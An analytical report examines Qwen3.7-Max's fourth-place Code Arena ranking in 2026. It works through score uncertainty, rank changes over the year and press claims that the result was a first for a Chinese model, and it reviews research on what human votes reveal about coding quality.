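The 17-point margin is similar in size to the gaps between Qwen3.7-Max and its neighbours, so it is wrong to call the interval "extremely narrow". GLM-5.1 was about 16 points below and Claude Opus 4.7 about 24 above. These gaps are a better comparison than the total score of 1,541, which includes Arena's arbitrary 1,000. Established models on the February table, with 8,000 votes or more, mostly had margins of 7 to 9 points. Among the models near the top of a leaderboard, a newcomer with 1,500 votes usually has one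 of the least certain scores. In an extreme case in late February, Arena ranked a Google model third in the HTML category on 222 votes, with a margin of 43 points.

The same estimate gives an approximate rank spread for May. If the established models had margins of about 10 points, the intervals for both Opus 4.7 entries started at around 1,555 to 1,560, close to the top of Qwen3.7-Max's interval, so Qwen3.7-Max's best possible rank was first or second. Its worst possible rank was about seventh, because its interval overlapped with those of the fifth-placed Claude model, GLM-5.1 and probably the seventh-placed model. In the February table, an OpenAI model in fourth place with 1,691 votes also had a worst possible rank of seventh. Its best possible rank was fourth, because the model above it was 30 points ahead.

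### From score gaps to wins

The comparisons below use Qwen3.7-Max's 1,541 points and the approximate late-May scores from Build Fast with AI, which are the least reliable figures here. The last row uses Arena's own scores for 5 June.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both could be off. The errors partly cancel out, so the combined margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Qwen3.7-Max has a margin of 17 points and a model with about 5,000 votes has a margin of 10, which gives a combined margin of about 20 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 in Codex joined the leaderboard only on 19 and 14 May, respectively, so it is safer to assume a margin of 17 points for each, which gives about 24 points when combined with Qwen3.7-Max's margin.

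| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points | Predicted wins in 100 for the higher model | Approximate error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | GLM-5.1 | 16 | 52 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max | 24 | 53 | 20 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Kimi K2.6 | 31 | 54 | 20 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46 | 57 | 24 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.5 (xHigh, in Codex) | about 60 | 59 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking variant (5 June) | Qwen3.7-Max | 30 | 54 | 20 or less |

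Qwen3.7-Max's leads over Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 are about twice the error or more, so luck in the voting is unlikely to explain them. Its lead over Kimi K2.6 also exceeds the error. Opus 4.7's lead over Qwen3.7-Max barely exceeded the error in late May, although the thinking variant's 30-point lead on 5 June is more convincing.

The gap to GLM-5.1 is within the margin of error. On these figures Qwen3.7-Max was still more likely to be the better model, but an announcement that Alibaba had overtaken Z.ai described a lead that another week of votes could have reversed. Arena's description of Qwen3.7-Max as "on par" with Claude Opus 4.6 was better supported. The thinking variant of Opus 4.6 was third, between Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.7, so it was at most about 24 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max. The ordinary version, if it was fifth, was at most about 16 points behind.

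A score gap can exceed the margin of error and still be hard to notice in use. A developer who gave the same ten requests to Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash would, on average, prefer Qwen3.7-Max's application for about six of them. It would take about 220 direct comparisons to establish a 57% win rate with 95% confidence, and about 1,800 to establish the 52% predicted against GLM-5.1.

### Which GPT-5.5

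Build Fast with AI puts "GPT-5.5 Xhigh" in eleventh place. Arena's changelog lists two entries for GPT-5.5, and only the one run in Codex, OpenAI's harness, had the Xhigh reasoning setting. The gap of about 60 points therefore applies to GPT-5.5 working in Codex.

The score of the "high" entry in late May is less clear. It must have been below 1,541, since every model above Qwen3.7-Max was a Claude model. But the reports don't name the models in seventh and ninth place, so the "high" entry could have held one of those places or ranked below eleventh. If it was seventh, the gap between its score and Qwen3.7-Max's was within the margin of error. A headline such as Jungco's, which says Qwen "beats" OpenAI, is correct about the order of the scores, but there is evidence of a difference larger than chance only for the Codex entry.

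Users vote on a finished application, and the harness affects how well a model can build one. It provides the model's tools, its instructions and feedback on its mistakes. Most models on Code Arena work inside Arena's own harness, so a vote between Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 in Codex compares two combinations of model and harness.

Later rankings suggest that the effect can be large. In the Reference-Based Design category on 23 November, Arena ranked GPT-5.4 in Codex 86th with high reasoning and 89th with medium, while GPT-5.4 without Codex was 102nd out of 162 models. Arena lists no reasoning setting for the entry without Codex, so part of the difference may come from how long the model reasoned. In WebDev Arena, a model's score could also depend on GPT-4.1-mini, which converted the code of models that could not return it in the required structure, as Epoch AI describes. Any mistake in the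 conversion would have counted against the original model.

The September table has three OpenAI rows priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with scores of 1,510, 1,487 and 1,458. They are probably versions of GPT-5.5. If so, versions of the same model differed by as much as 52 points, more than the gap between Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. The highest-scoring of the three was 7 points behind Qwen3.7-Max in September, well within the margin of error.

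### Why the score fell afterwards

Qwen3.7-Max had 1,537 points on 5 June and 1,530 on 19 June, and the matching row in the September table has 1,517. Both June scores are within the range estimated for May, so chance variation in the votes could explain the change since then. The September score is a few points below that range. Chance could still explain it, since about one interval in twenty misses the true value, but other causes probably contributed.

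One is that a new model makes headlines when its first score is high, and high first scores are more often lucky than unlucky. As votes accumulate, such scores tend to fall. MiniMax M3, another new Chinese model, had 1,528 points on 5 June and 1,505 two weeks later, according to Arena. Over the same period, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro rose from 1,466 to 1,471 and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B stayed at 1,201, so scores were not falling across the whole leaderboard.

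A model's score can change even when it receives almost no new votes, because Arena fits all the scores together. On 11 December 2025, an OpenAI model was second on LMArena's leaderboard, with 1,486 points from 1,641 votes. By 29 December its score had fallen to 1,480, but it had received only six more votes, which could hardly explain the drop. Meanwhile, the leaderboard had gained about 23,000 votes and four models. Those votes changed the estimated strength of the model's past opponents, and therefore how much its old wins and losses counted towards its score. The top Claude model fell by 7 points in the same period and Google's best by 11.

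A model's score does not fall simply because a stronger rival arrives, since the formula accounts for expected losses. On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 points to Qwen3.7-Max's 1,530, so Qwen3.7-Max should have won about 33 of 100 battles against it. Its score would stay the same if it won 33 but fall if it won only 25, even though it was building the same applications as before. The kinds of requests people make also change over time, and a model that is better at games than at company websites will lose points as requests for games become less common.

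Arena sometimes changes which votes count. In May it warned that adding older votes from direct chats could make scores "shift slightly", although those votes may not have counted on Code Arena. On 12 July it did change the Code Arena leaderboard, recalculating Claude Fable 5's score using only votes from 1 July onwards. That could also have altered the scores of models compared with Fable 5 in June.

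Rank is even less stable than score, since it depends on which other models are on the board. Qwen3.7-Max dropped from 4th to 38th between late May and early September. In September, 27 models scored above 1,541, so Qwen3.7-Max would have ranked about 28th even if it had kept its original score. Stronger competitors therefore account for roughly 24 of the 34 places it lost, and the drop in its own score accounts for the other ten.

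The two Chinese models that Arena compared in May were in the same order in September. A Z.ai row in the September table matches GLM-5.1, with a score of 1,508, a margin of error of 7 points and 10,216 votes. It was 9 points behind Qwen3.7-Max, which was still within the combined error of about 11 points after more than three months and thousands of additional votes on each model.

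## Checking the claim of a first for a Chinese model

Qwen3.7-Max was not the first Chinese model to rank this high. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had come third on the same leaderboard six weeks earlier, in April 2026, and a DeepSeek model reportedly shared first place on its predecessor, WebDev Arena, in June 2025. Press reports about the late May leaderboard itself were mostly correct. For instance, Alibaba was, as reported, the only company besides Anthropic in the top five. Qwen3.7-Max's 1,541 points was very probably the highest score any Chinese model had reached on Code Arena until then.

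### What the media claimed

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese AI news platform, used the boldest wording. According to 陳, it said this was the first time a large model developed in China had entered the world's "first tier" in programming. 陳 shortened this in the headline to a first in the history of Chinese AI. The article also says that unnamed developers abroad compared the result to a Chinese model winning its first ticket to the coding final.

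As other outlets retold them, the South China Morning Post's claims were about which other developers were on the leaderboard. Jungco, citing the newspaper, writes that Alibaba was the only non-US developer in the top five, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Feedbagel makes nearly the same claim, and VietTimes calls Alibaba the only Chinese representative there.

A single table can show that Alibaba was the only non-American company in the top five on a given day, but showing that it was the first requires checking the earlier tables too.

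Neither Arena nor Qwen (2026), posting for Alibaba, claimed more than the top place among Chinese labs.

| Claim | Who carried it | True in late May? | True as a first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in the "first tier" of programming | 陳, after Xinzhiyuan | Yes, if the top five counts | No, GLM-5.1 was third in April |
| Only non-Claude model in the top five | 陳 | Yes | No, GLM-5.1 probably held that position until Qwen3.7-Max arrived |
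| Only non-US developer in the top five | Jungco, Feedbagel | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Ahead of OpenAI and Google | Jungco, Feedbagel | Yes | No, GLM-5.1 was ahead of both in April |

### GLM-5.1 in April

Z.ai opened GLM-5.1 to paying customers on 27 March 2026 and published its parameters on 7 April. Arena added the model to Code Arena on 9 April. According to an earlier post by Build Fast with AI (2026), Arena confirmed on 10 April that it was in third place with 1,530 points.

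*GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives GLM-5.1 the same place and score, behind Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,542 points, and its thinking variant, with 1,548. Since Anthropic held both higher places, every OpenAI and Google model on the board ranked below GLM-5.1. These included GPT-5.4 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which Arena had listed by mid-March.

The evidence for this is good, though it doesn't include Arena's original announcement. The changelog shows when GLM-5.1 joined but gives no ranks. Two publishers agree on the place and the score, and one also lists the scores of the models above. Arena's post about Qwen3.7-Max is also consistent with this, because it names GLM-5.1 as the Chinese model Alibaba had just passed.

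The claim depends on the meaning of "first tier", which 陳 does not define. If it means the top five, GLM-5.1 was already there in April. If it means the top three, only GLM-5.1 of the two qualifies. A cut-off at, say, 1,540 points would admit Qwen3.7-Max and exclude GLM-5.1, but nobody proposed one, and it would be an odd place to draw a line.

The claim also fails if it is judged by distance from the leader. GLM-5.1 was 18 points behind first place in April, and Qwen3.7-Max was about 24 to 30 points behind in May. By Arena's formula, GLM-5.1 would have won about 47 of 100 battles against the leading model at the time, and Qwen3.7-Max about 46. Both new models had margins of error wider than the difference between those gaps, so they came about equally close.

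### Who was in the top five before Qwen3.7-Max

The claims with "only" were accurate on the day, since Claude models held the other four places in the top five.

However, before Alibaba's model arrived, Z.ai, another Chinese company, was probably the only company besides Anthropic in the top five. Build Fast with AI ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.1 sixth in late May. Without Qwen3.7-Max, it would be fifth, behind four Claude entries.

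In the same table, Anthropic, Alibaba and Z.ai held the first six places, so OpenAI's and Google's models must have ranked seventh or lower, and two Chinese companies were ahead of both that week. Qwen3.7-Max did beat newer rivals than GLM-5.1 had faced in April, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the board later, but GLM-5.1 was also ahead of those two models.

### DeepSeek's shared first place in 2025

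The older counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, released on 28 May 2025. AiFun's *LMArena's latest list* reports that in June the model tied for first place on WebDev Arena with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and scored higher than Claude.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for GLM-5.1 because it is a second-hand account of Arena's table. AiFun republished the piece from Machine Heart (机器之心), a Chinese technology outlet. However, the piece gives the specific versions of the rival models, which makes a mix-up less likely.

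The three models could be "tied" without having equal scores, because the rank Arena published at that time was the better end of what is now the rank spread. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of Arena's text ranking from 12 June 2025, lists four models in third place, with 1,425, 1,423, 1,420 and 1,417 points.

The last of the four scored 1,417 with a margin of 4 points, so its interval reached 1,421. The intervals of the two leading models began above that, at 1,471 and 1,439. The interval of the model with 1,425 points began at 1,420, so it overlapped with that of the last model. Only two models therefore counted as better than the last model, which ranked third although five models had higher scores.

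WebDev Arena presumably followed the same rule. In July 2025, Arena still warned that wider intervals would bring more ties. DeepSeek's tie for first therefore means no model was ahead of it by more than the margin of error. Its score may well have been the second highest, since AiFun says that it passed Claude Opus 4 but not that it passed Gemini.

Arena later began ranking models by score alone, so "first" in 2025 and "fourth" in 2026 are hard to compare. Under the old rule, Qwen3.7-Max would probably have been first or second, and GLM-5.1 would probably have shared first place in April. GLM-5.1 was 18 points behind the leader, but with a margin of error of 17 points on its own score and about 8 on the leader's, their intervals would have overlapped.

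DeepSeek's result counts against the idea that no Chinese model had been in the first tier before. R1-0528 was statistically level with the best models from Google and Anthropic, which puts it in the first tier on any ordinary definition. The three-place difference between R1-0528 and Qwen3.7-Max doesn't prove that R1-0528 stood meaningfully higher.

Xinzhiyuan's claim was about programming in general, not just web development, so the coding category of Arena's text leaderboard is also relevant. In that category, people vote on written answers to programming questions. AiFun reports that R1-0528 was second there. The preview of Qwen3.7-Max was 17th in the same category in the table that IT之家 published on 10 August 2026.

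### Whether 1,541 was a record

Alibaba has a better case on the score itself. Qwen3.7-Max's 1,541 points are above the highest earlier score on record for a Chinese model on Code Arena, GLM-5.1's 1,530 in April. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, but there are two ways to address this.

In late May Qwen3.7-Max had 1,541 points on the Code Arena leaderboard and GLM-5.1 had about 1,525, a difference within the margin of error. The two can also be compared through Claude Opus 4.6, a model that did not change. In April GLM-5.1 was 12 points below the ordinary version of Opus 4.6. In May Qwen3.7-Max was fourth, directly above a Claude model that was probably the same version. Both comparisons favour Qwen3.7-Max.

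This also explains how a stronger model could rank lower. GLM-5.1 came third before Arena listed Claude Opus 4.7. When Qwen3.7-Max arrived, two versions of Opus 4.7 held the first two places, and without them it would have been second.

Another Chinese model might have scored above 1,541 for a few days and then dropped back, but this is unlikely. Kimi K2.6, which joined the leaderboard on 22 April, had about 1,510 points in late May, so it would have had to lose more than 30 points in a month. WebDev Arena scores are not comparable because they are on a separate scale.

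The result was a clear step up for Alibaba. Arena had added eight Alibaba models to Code Arena between 24 February and 7 May, from the small Qwen3.5-27B to a preview of Qwen3.6-Max. None of them was ahead of GLM-5.1 when Qwen3.7-Max arrived, or Alibaba would already have been the top-ranked Chinese lab. A more careful headline would have said that Alibaba had overtaken Z.ai and had its best result so far against Anthropic.

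### How a high placing turned into a first

The Code Arena leaderboard shows only current rankings. In late May, it listed one Chinese model in fourth place and the next in sixth, with no sign that the sixth-place model had once been third.

GLM-5.1 lost those places because new models entered above it, while its own score fell by only about 5 points over the whole period. Arena added Claude Opus 4.7 on 17 April and its thinking variant on 21 April, which moved GLM-5.1 from third to fifth. It dropped to sixth when Qwen3.7-Max was added. DeepSeek's result was even harder to notice because it was on a leaderboard that Arena had replaced.

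The background in 陳's article has the same weakness, as it describes Claude as having almost monopolised the ranking for the past year. The leaderboard was only six months old, an OpenAI model had been second in December, and GLM-5.1 had been third in April.

Some of the confusion also comes from the word "first", which can mean the earliest ever or the first one reached when reading down the list. 陳 also calls Qwen3.7-Max number one among non-Claude models, which was correct. In its post of 28 May, Build Fast with AI called it "the first non-Anthropic, non-Western model in the top tier". That is fine as a description of its position in the table, but as a historical claim it contradicts what the same company had published about GLM-5.1 in April.

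The word "only" can be similarly misread. Feedbagel's summary describes Alibaba as the only non-US company to *break into* the top five, which a reader could easily take to mean that no other had ever done it.

Media outlets also tend to treat each new result as a turning point. In 2025, Machine Heart called DeepSeek's shared first place a milestone for open-source AI. A year later, TMTPost called Qwen3.7-Max's fourth place a significant milestone.

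This was easy to check because Arena's announcement named GLM-5.1, the changelog gives the date that model joined, and coverage from that week gives its rank. The quickest way to test a claim of a first on any leaderboard is to look up the highest rank previously held by the model that the newcomer overtook.

### Chinese models after May

Alibaba lost its place as the top-ranked Chinese lab in mid-June. On 16 June Arena (2026) announced that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had entered in second place, 29 points ahead of the thinking variant of Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 ranked second in the React category and fourth in HTML.

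According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and ahead of every version of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended the model. For a time, a Chinese model therefore seems to have ranked highest among the models on the leaderboard that were available to developers, which has a better claim to be called a first than anything that happened in May.

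Chinese models did best on the leaderboard in August. In the table that IT之家 published on 3 August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was second with 1,676 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was fourth with 1,668. A week later, IT之家 reported four Chinese models in the top eight, with GLM-5.2 seventh and a DeepSeek model eighth. Kimi K3 was then 11 points behind Claude Opus 5, within the combined margin of error of about 16 points.

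Kimi K3 was well ahead of Fable 5 and may have led the board for a few days if it was listed before Arena added Claude Opus 5 on 27 July. The changelog does not record when Kimi K3 joined Code Arena.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Qwen3.8-Max entered in fourth place, as its predecessor had in May. This time Alibaba could not call itself the top-ranked Chinese lab, because Moonshot AI was ahead of it.

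Chinese models ranked lower in the autumn, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined the leaderboard in early September and Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists a newer build of Qwen3.8-Max as the highest-ranked Chinese model on 19 October, in tenth place. By 16 November, according to IT之家, the highest-ranked was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth.

Alibaba's Qwen4 Max improved on that a week later, entering the 23 November table in ninth place with 1,751 points (IT之家, 2026). Three other newcomers, two from OpenAI and one from Google, ranked above it, and without them it would have been sixth. It was still ninth in IT之家's table of 30 November, with a margin of 16 points. The models in fifth to eighth place and in tenth all scored within that margin.

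The table below shows the highest-ranked Chinese model at different dates through the year. The last column applies Arena's formula to the score gap between that model and the leader at the time. Unlike the raw scores, these results can be compared across dates.

| Date in 2026 | Best-placed Chinese model | Place | Score | Points behind first | Expected wins in 100 against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
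| 10 April | GLM-5.1 | 3 | 1,530 | 18 | 47 |
| 24 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | 1,541 | about 24 to 30 | about 46 |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 | 2 | 1,593 | 61 | 41 |
| 10 August | Kimi K3 | 2 | 1,675 | 11 | 48 |
| 19 October | Qwen3.8-Max (September build) | 10 | 1,674 | 139 | 31 |
| 16 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 1,687 | 151 | 30 |
| 30 November | Qwen4 Max | 9 | 1,752 | 70 | 40 |

A model can place higher on the leaderboard while being further behind the leader. GLM-5.2 was second in June and Qwen3.7-Max was fourth in May, but GLM-5.2 was at least twice as far behind the leader. Fable 5 led by a wide margin in June, and GLM-5.2 had the highest score among the other models.

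The gap hasn't followed a steady trend either. On 25 June, Arena (2026) wrote that the frontier gap in this kind of coding was "closing fast", pointing to the rise of Z.ai's models from 1,408 points for GLM-4.6 to 1,595 for GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had 1,665 points that day, so GLM-5.2 was 70 points behind, whereas GLM-5.1 had been 18 points behind the leader in April. The gap grew because Anthropic's scores rose faster than Z.ai's over those two months.

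A model's rank depends heavily on how recently its competitors released theirs. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared about a week after GLM-5.1. Qwen3.8-Max rose from 1,667 to 1,671 points between 10 August and 30 November but dropped from fourth place to 21st. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 4 points and fell five places in a single week in November.

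## What the votes do and do not show about coding ability

Qwen3.7-Max's fourth place shows that voters liked its web front ends about as much as those of the Claude models ranked near it. Researchers who have rechecked such votes find that experts usually agree with voters about which of two running applications is better. But most voters try an application only briefly before voting, and they see little of what makes software secure or easy to maintain.

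### The case for votes

The questions in a fixed coding test can end up in a model's training data. Code Arena's users write new requests every day, so developers can't prepare a model for all of them. They can still prepare it for common requests, such as chess games and copies of well-known sites.

Voters also judge the software by using it, which can reveal failures in code that looks correct. Someone who tries a chess game, for example, will notice at once if the pieces don't move.

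Voters can judge qualities for which nobody has written a test. A program can check that a bakery's website has a menu and a phone number. It is much harder to check automatically whether customers will find the opening hours quickly or whether the page looks inviting. Pleasing the user is a large part of a front end's purpose, and votes measure that directly.

### What a voter cannot easily see

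Suppose two models each build a members-only shop with a login page. One shop checks passwords properly and the other accepts anything. A voter who logs in to the second shop with made-up details may not realise that this is a fault, and may even find that shop easier to use.

Other bugs appear only in unusual situations, for example when a customer removes the last item from the basket or opens the shop in two windows. Poorly organised code is also hard to notice, because it may work during the vote and cause trouble only when a developer has to change it months later.

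Much professional programming consists of changing existing software. A developer has to find the right place in a large codebase, follow the team's conventions and avoid breaking other features. A Code Arena battle starts from an empty project, and follow-up requests only make a model revise the code it has just written. Most votes on Qwen3.7-Max also involved little or no server-side logic, such as the code that stores a shop's orders or takes payments.

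### Voting after running the code

BigCodeArena is a research platform, separate from the company Arena, on which people can run and edit the code before they vote. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the platform's first five months, from February 2025. Users from more than 500 internet addresses held 14,123 conversations with ten models, in ten programming languages. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. For the ranking, they kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code ran.

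Users saw both results together, after the slower model had finished, so speed could not influence their votes as it might on Code Arena.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.3 came last. The order was similar when the researchers compared only programs that ran in the same environment or used the same language. Some languages had different winners. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which ranked near the middle overall, had the highest win rate in Rust, although some single-language win rates could come from as few as three conversations.

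To check the votes, two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. They had to run all the code and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the voters did about as well as a second expert would have.

This is good evidence that the votes weren't careless, but weaker evidence that the preferred programs were correct. The experts judged the programs much as the voters did, by trying them out for a few minutes, so both groups could have missed the same hidden faults.

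In 5,557 recorded sessions with running applications, 72% of users stopped testing within 30 seconds and only 5.5% continued for more than two minutes. A typical session with a React application lasted about half a minute and included six clicks. That is long enough to notice a broken button or an ugly layout, but not to finish a game of chess. Arena has not published similar figures for Code Arena, where people may test for longer.

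Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the votes. Each of 15 models chose A, B or a tie, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots. Adding the results improved the accuracy of 13 models. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, while one of the two that got worse fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Seeing the program run evidently helps in judging it, as supporters of voting argue. But even the best model mispredicted about a third of the votes, so it couldn't have replaced the voters.

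### Rechecking votes from WebDev Arena

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined votes from WebDev Arena, Code Arena's predecessor. The researchers first removed unclear requests and applications that did not run. Two experts then gave new judgments on 100 of the remaining comparisons, using the working applications.

When ties counted as a separate answer, the experts matched the original votes 53.0% of the time and each other 65.0% of the time. Many of the disagreements were about whether two applications were close enough to call a tie. With ties left out, the experts matched each other in 91.3% of cases and the voters in 77.4%, so in nearly a quarter of the clear choices an expert preferred the application that the user had rejected.

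The users were not necessarily wrong, since they were judging their own requests, but the experts were probably better at finding faults. That matters to anyone who needs software that meets a professional standard.

The researchers then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each request, covering the request's purpose, how the page looks and how it behaves in use. In a trial on 50 comparisons, agreement between experts rose to 92.0% with ties included and 95.5% with ties excluded. Part of this improvement is automatic, because people who follow the same checklist look for the same things. Checklists are still an easy way to make judgements more consistent, and Code Arena's voters don't have one.

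On the final set of 654 comparisons, the best automatic judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a human judge. Li and colleagues also tested automatic judges on 502 questions about whether a feature of a web page worked. When GPT-4.1 judged from the code that a feature worked, it was right 72.1% of the time. An AI agent that clicked through the pages was right 82.4% of the time when it judged that a feature worked, but it missed about 30% of the working features. Buyers have reason to both read the code and try the page, because the two methods catch different mistakes.

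### Looks and personal taste

Appearance clearly matters to voters, although it is hard to say how much. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) asked people to compare interactive pages with ordinary chatbot answers and explain their choices. Visual appeal was the most common theme, at 23.4% of the total, followed by how well the information was organised (14.9%) and how easy it was to take in (14.5%). Interaction quality made up only 5.5%. The shares might be different if people were comparing two web applications instead of a page and a text answer.

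Screenshots alone are a poor guide to which application people will prefer. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts fell from 70.3% to 60.6% when it was given only screenshots of the opening pages. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested several more judges on the same comparisons, again using only images, and all did poorly. It attributes this to some preferences depending on how well a page does its job or how it responds to the user. However, the experts used checklists that covered behaviour, so ordinary voters may rely more on looks than these results suggest.

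People also have different tastes. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants chose between two versions of a generated screen, and any two participants agreed 62.4% of the time on average, compared with about 50% by guessing. They disagreed most about login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms and conditions.

A score built from about 1,500 votes averages many people's tastes. It predicts fairly well what a random user will like, which makes it more useful to a company that builds websites for the public than to a team that wants an internal tool to suit its own habits.

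### Comparing votes with automatic tests

Several groups have compared vote-based rankings with rankings from automatic tests. They generally find that the two are correlated, but how strongly depends on what the test measures.

Traditional tests run a program and check its output. The BigCodeArena ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems scored this way (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Its correlation was 0.68 with Arena's text-based coding ranking and 0.50 with WebDev Arena, though the latter rose to 0.68 when only BigCodeArena's votes on plain web pages were counted. These figures come from ten models at most. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so 0.43 doesn't establish a relationship with BigCodeBench.

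Tests of correct output don't check whether the model followed the user's other instructions. In an example from *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A program that used another method would output the right numbers without meeting the request. The researchers collected 30 instructions of this kind, covering areas such as code style, documentation and error handling, and wrote an automatic check for each. They tested 31 models on more than 2,000 programming problems, adding five instructions to each problem.

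A score combining correct output and instruction following matched the models' ratings on Arena's text-based coding leaderboard better than either measure alone. Among the strongest models, instruction following made the most difference. This supports the claim that votes capture something useful that ordinary tests miss. However, the finding is about written answers to coding questions and doesn't directly apply to the web applications on Code Arena.

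The same experiments show why maintainability needs to be tested separately. The best model followed all five instructions on fewer than half of the problems. Adding the instructions also made the models' programs fail more often, even though no instruction changed what the program had to do. Voters judging a web page would rarely notice whether its code followed a team's rules for style or documentation.

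### A test that uses the applications for longer

In September 2026, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent published *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an automatic test of 17 models, including Qwen3.7-Max. They gave each model the same 369 requests from users of Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. An AI agent tried out each resulting application for up to 100 steps. The test recorded which parts of the code had run and pointed the agent towards the parts it had not reached. AI judges rated each application's looks and usability and checked it against a list of requirements.

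The resulting order had a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's ranking of 10 September. The votes therefore separate strong models from weak ones much as a more thorough test does. Because the 17 models were very different, the high correlation is weaker evidence about the order of models ranked next to each other.

Qwen3.7-Max came 13th, one place above GLM-5.1. The table shows its results alongside those of four other models.

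| Model | Place out of 17 | Looks, out of 100 | Usability, out of 100 | Functional requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 8 | 48.7 | 61.3 | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 36.6 | 54.8 | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 35.7 | 54.6 | 92.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 17 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 87.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 are in the same order here as on Code Arena in May. GPT-5.5 beat all three here, but in May the version in Codex was about 60 points behind Qwen3.7-Max. Different software could explain some of the change, because the other models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code here instead of Arena's own harness.

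Voters may rate MiniMax-M3 higher than the quality of its code justifies, though one model isn't enough to show a general pattern. In early June it was only 9 points behind Qwen3.7-Max on Code Arena. In Tencent's test, its pages looked better than Qwen3.7-Max's, but it came last for usability and for meeting requirements.

The test also has weaknesses. Tencent develops some of the models in it, including the one in fifth place, and has not released the requests or the code. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models being tested. When the researchers used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge instead, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order, but Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 swapped places, so their order is as uncertain here as it was on Code Arena.

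Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with 197 human votes, which reviewers had checked and corrected. The scores and votes agreed in 85.3% of cases. In the 50 comparisons where the scores showed a large difference in quality, they disagreed only once. In that case, the voter rejected a plainer Sudoku that worked in favor of a polished game that crashed soon after the player entered it. Such a vote is also possible on Code Arena, but this sample suggests it is rare when the difference in quality is large.

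### How ranks change with the task

A model can be better at some kinds of web development than at others. Arena compared leading models across its seven categories, and the thinking variant of Claude Opus 4.7 ranked high in all of them. GPT-5.5 at the "high" setting also did well overall and was especially strong in simulations and games. Meta's Muse Spark did best with practical sites, such as company websites and consumer apps. Arena described GLM-5.1 as strong across the categories, but with different strengths from Kimi K2.6. It showed the ranks in charts and did not state exact places in the text.

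GPT-5.5's overall place may understate how well it builds physics simulations, since simulations make up only about 15% of requests. Qwen3.7-Max was not in the comparison, so it could also be better at some types of request and worse at others than its fourth place suggests.

The differences are larger for work beyond front ends. In the summer of 2026, Arena opened two more leaderboards that cover some of what the WebDev votes leave out.

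#### Agent Arena

Arena launched Agent Arena on 4 June 2026, ten days after it listed Qwen3.7-Max on Code Arena. Models on Agent Arena carry out users' own tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. In one week, users gave them 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% debugging it. The rest included research, planning and writing documents, so Agent Arena is not purely a coding leaderboard.

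Users don't choose between two results. Arena assigns each session a model at random and measures how the work goes. At launch it used five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user praises the model more often than they complain
- whether the model fixes a mistake after a correction
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

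For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average for all models. Arena then averages the five scores. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by preventing a model from getting easier tasks just because certain users prefer it.

Part of the ranking still depends on users' opinions. If a model builds an online shop with an insecure login and the user is happy with it, the session counts as a success. The signals for failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools depend less on users' opinions, because they record errors that the user may never notice.

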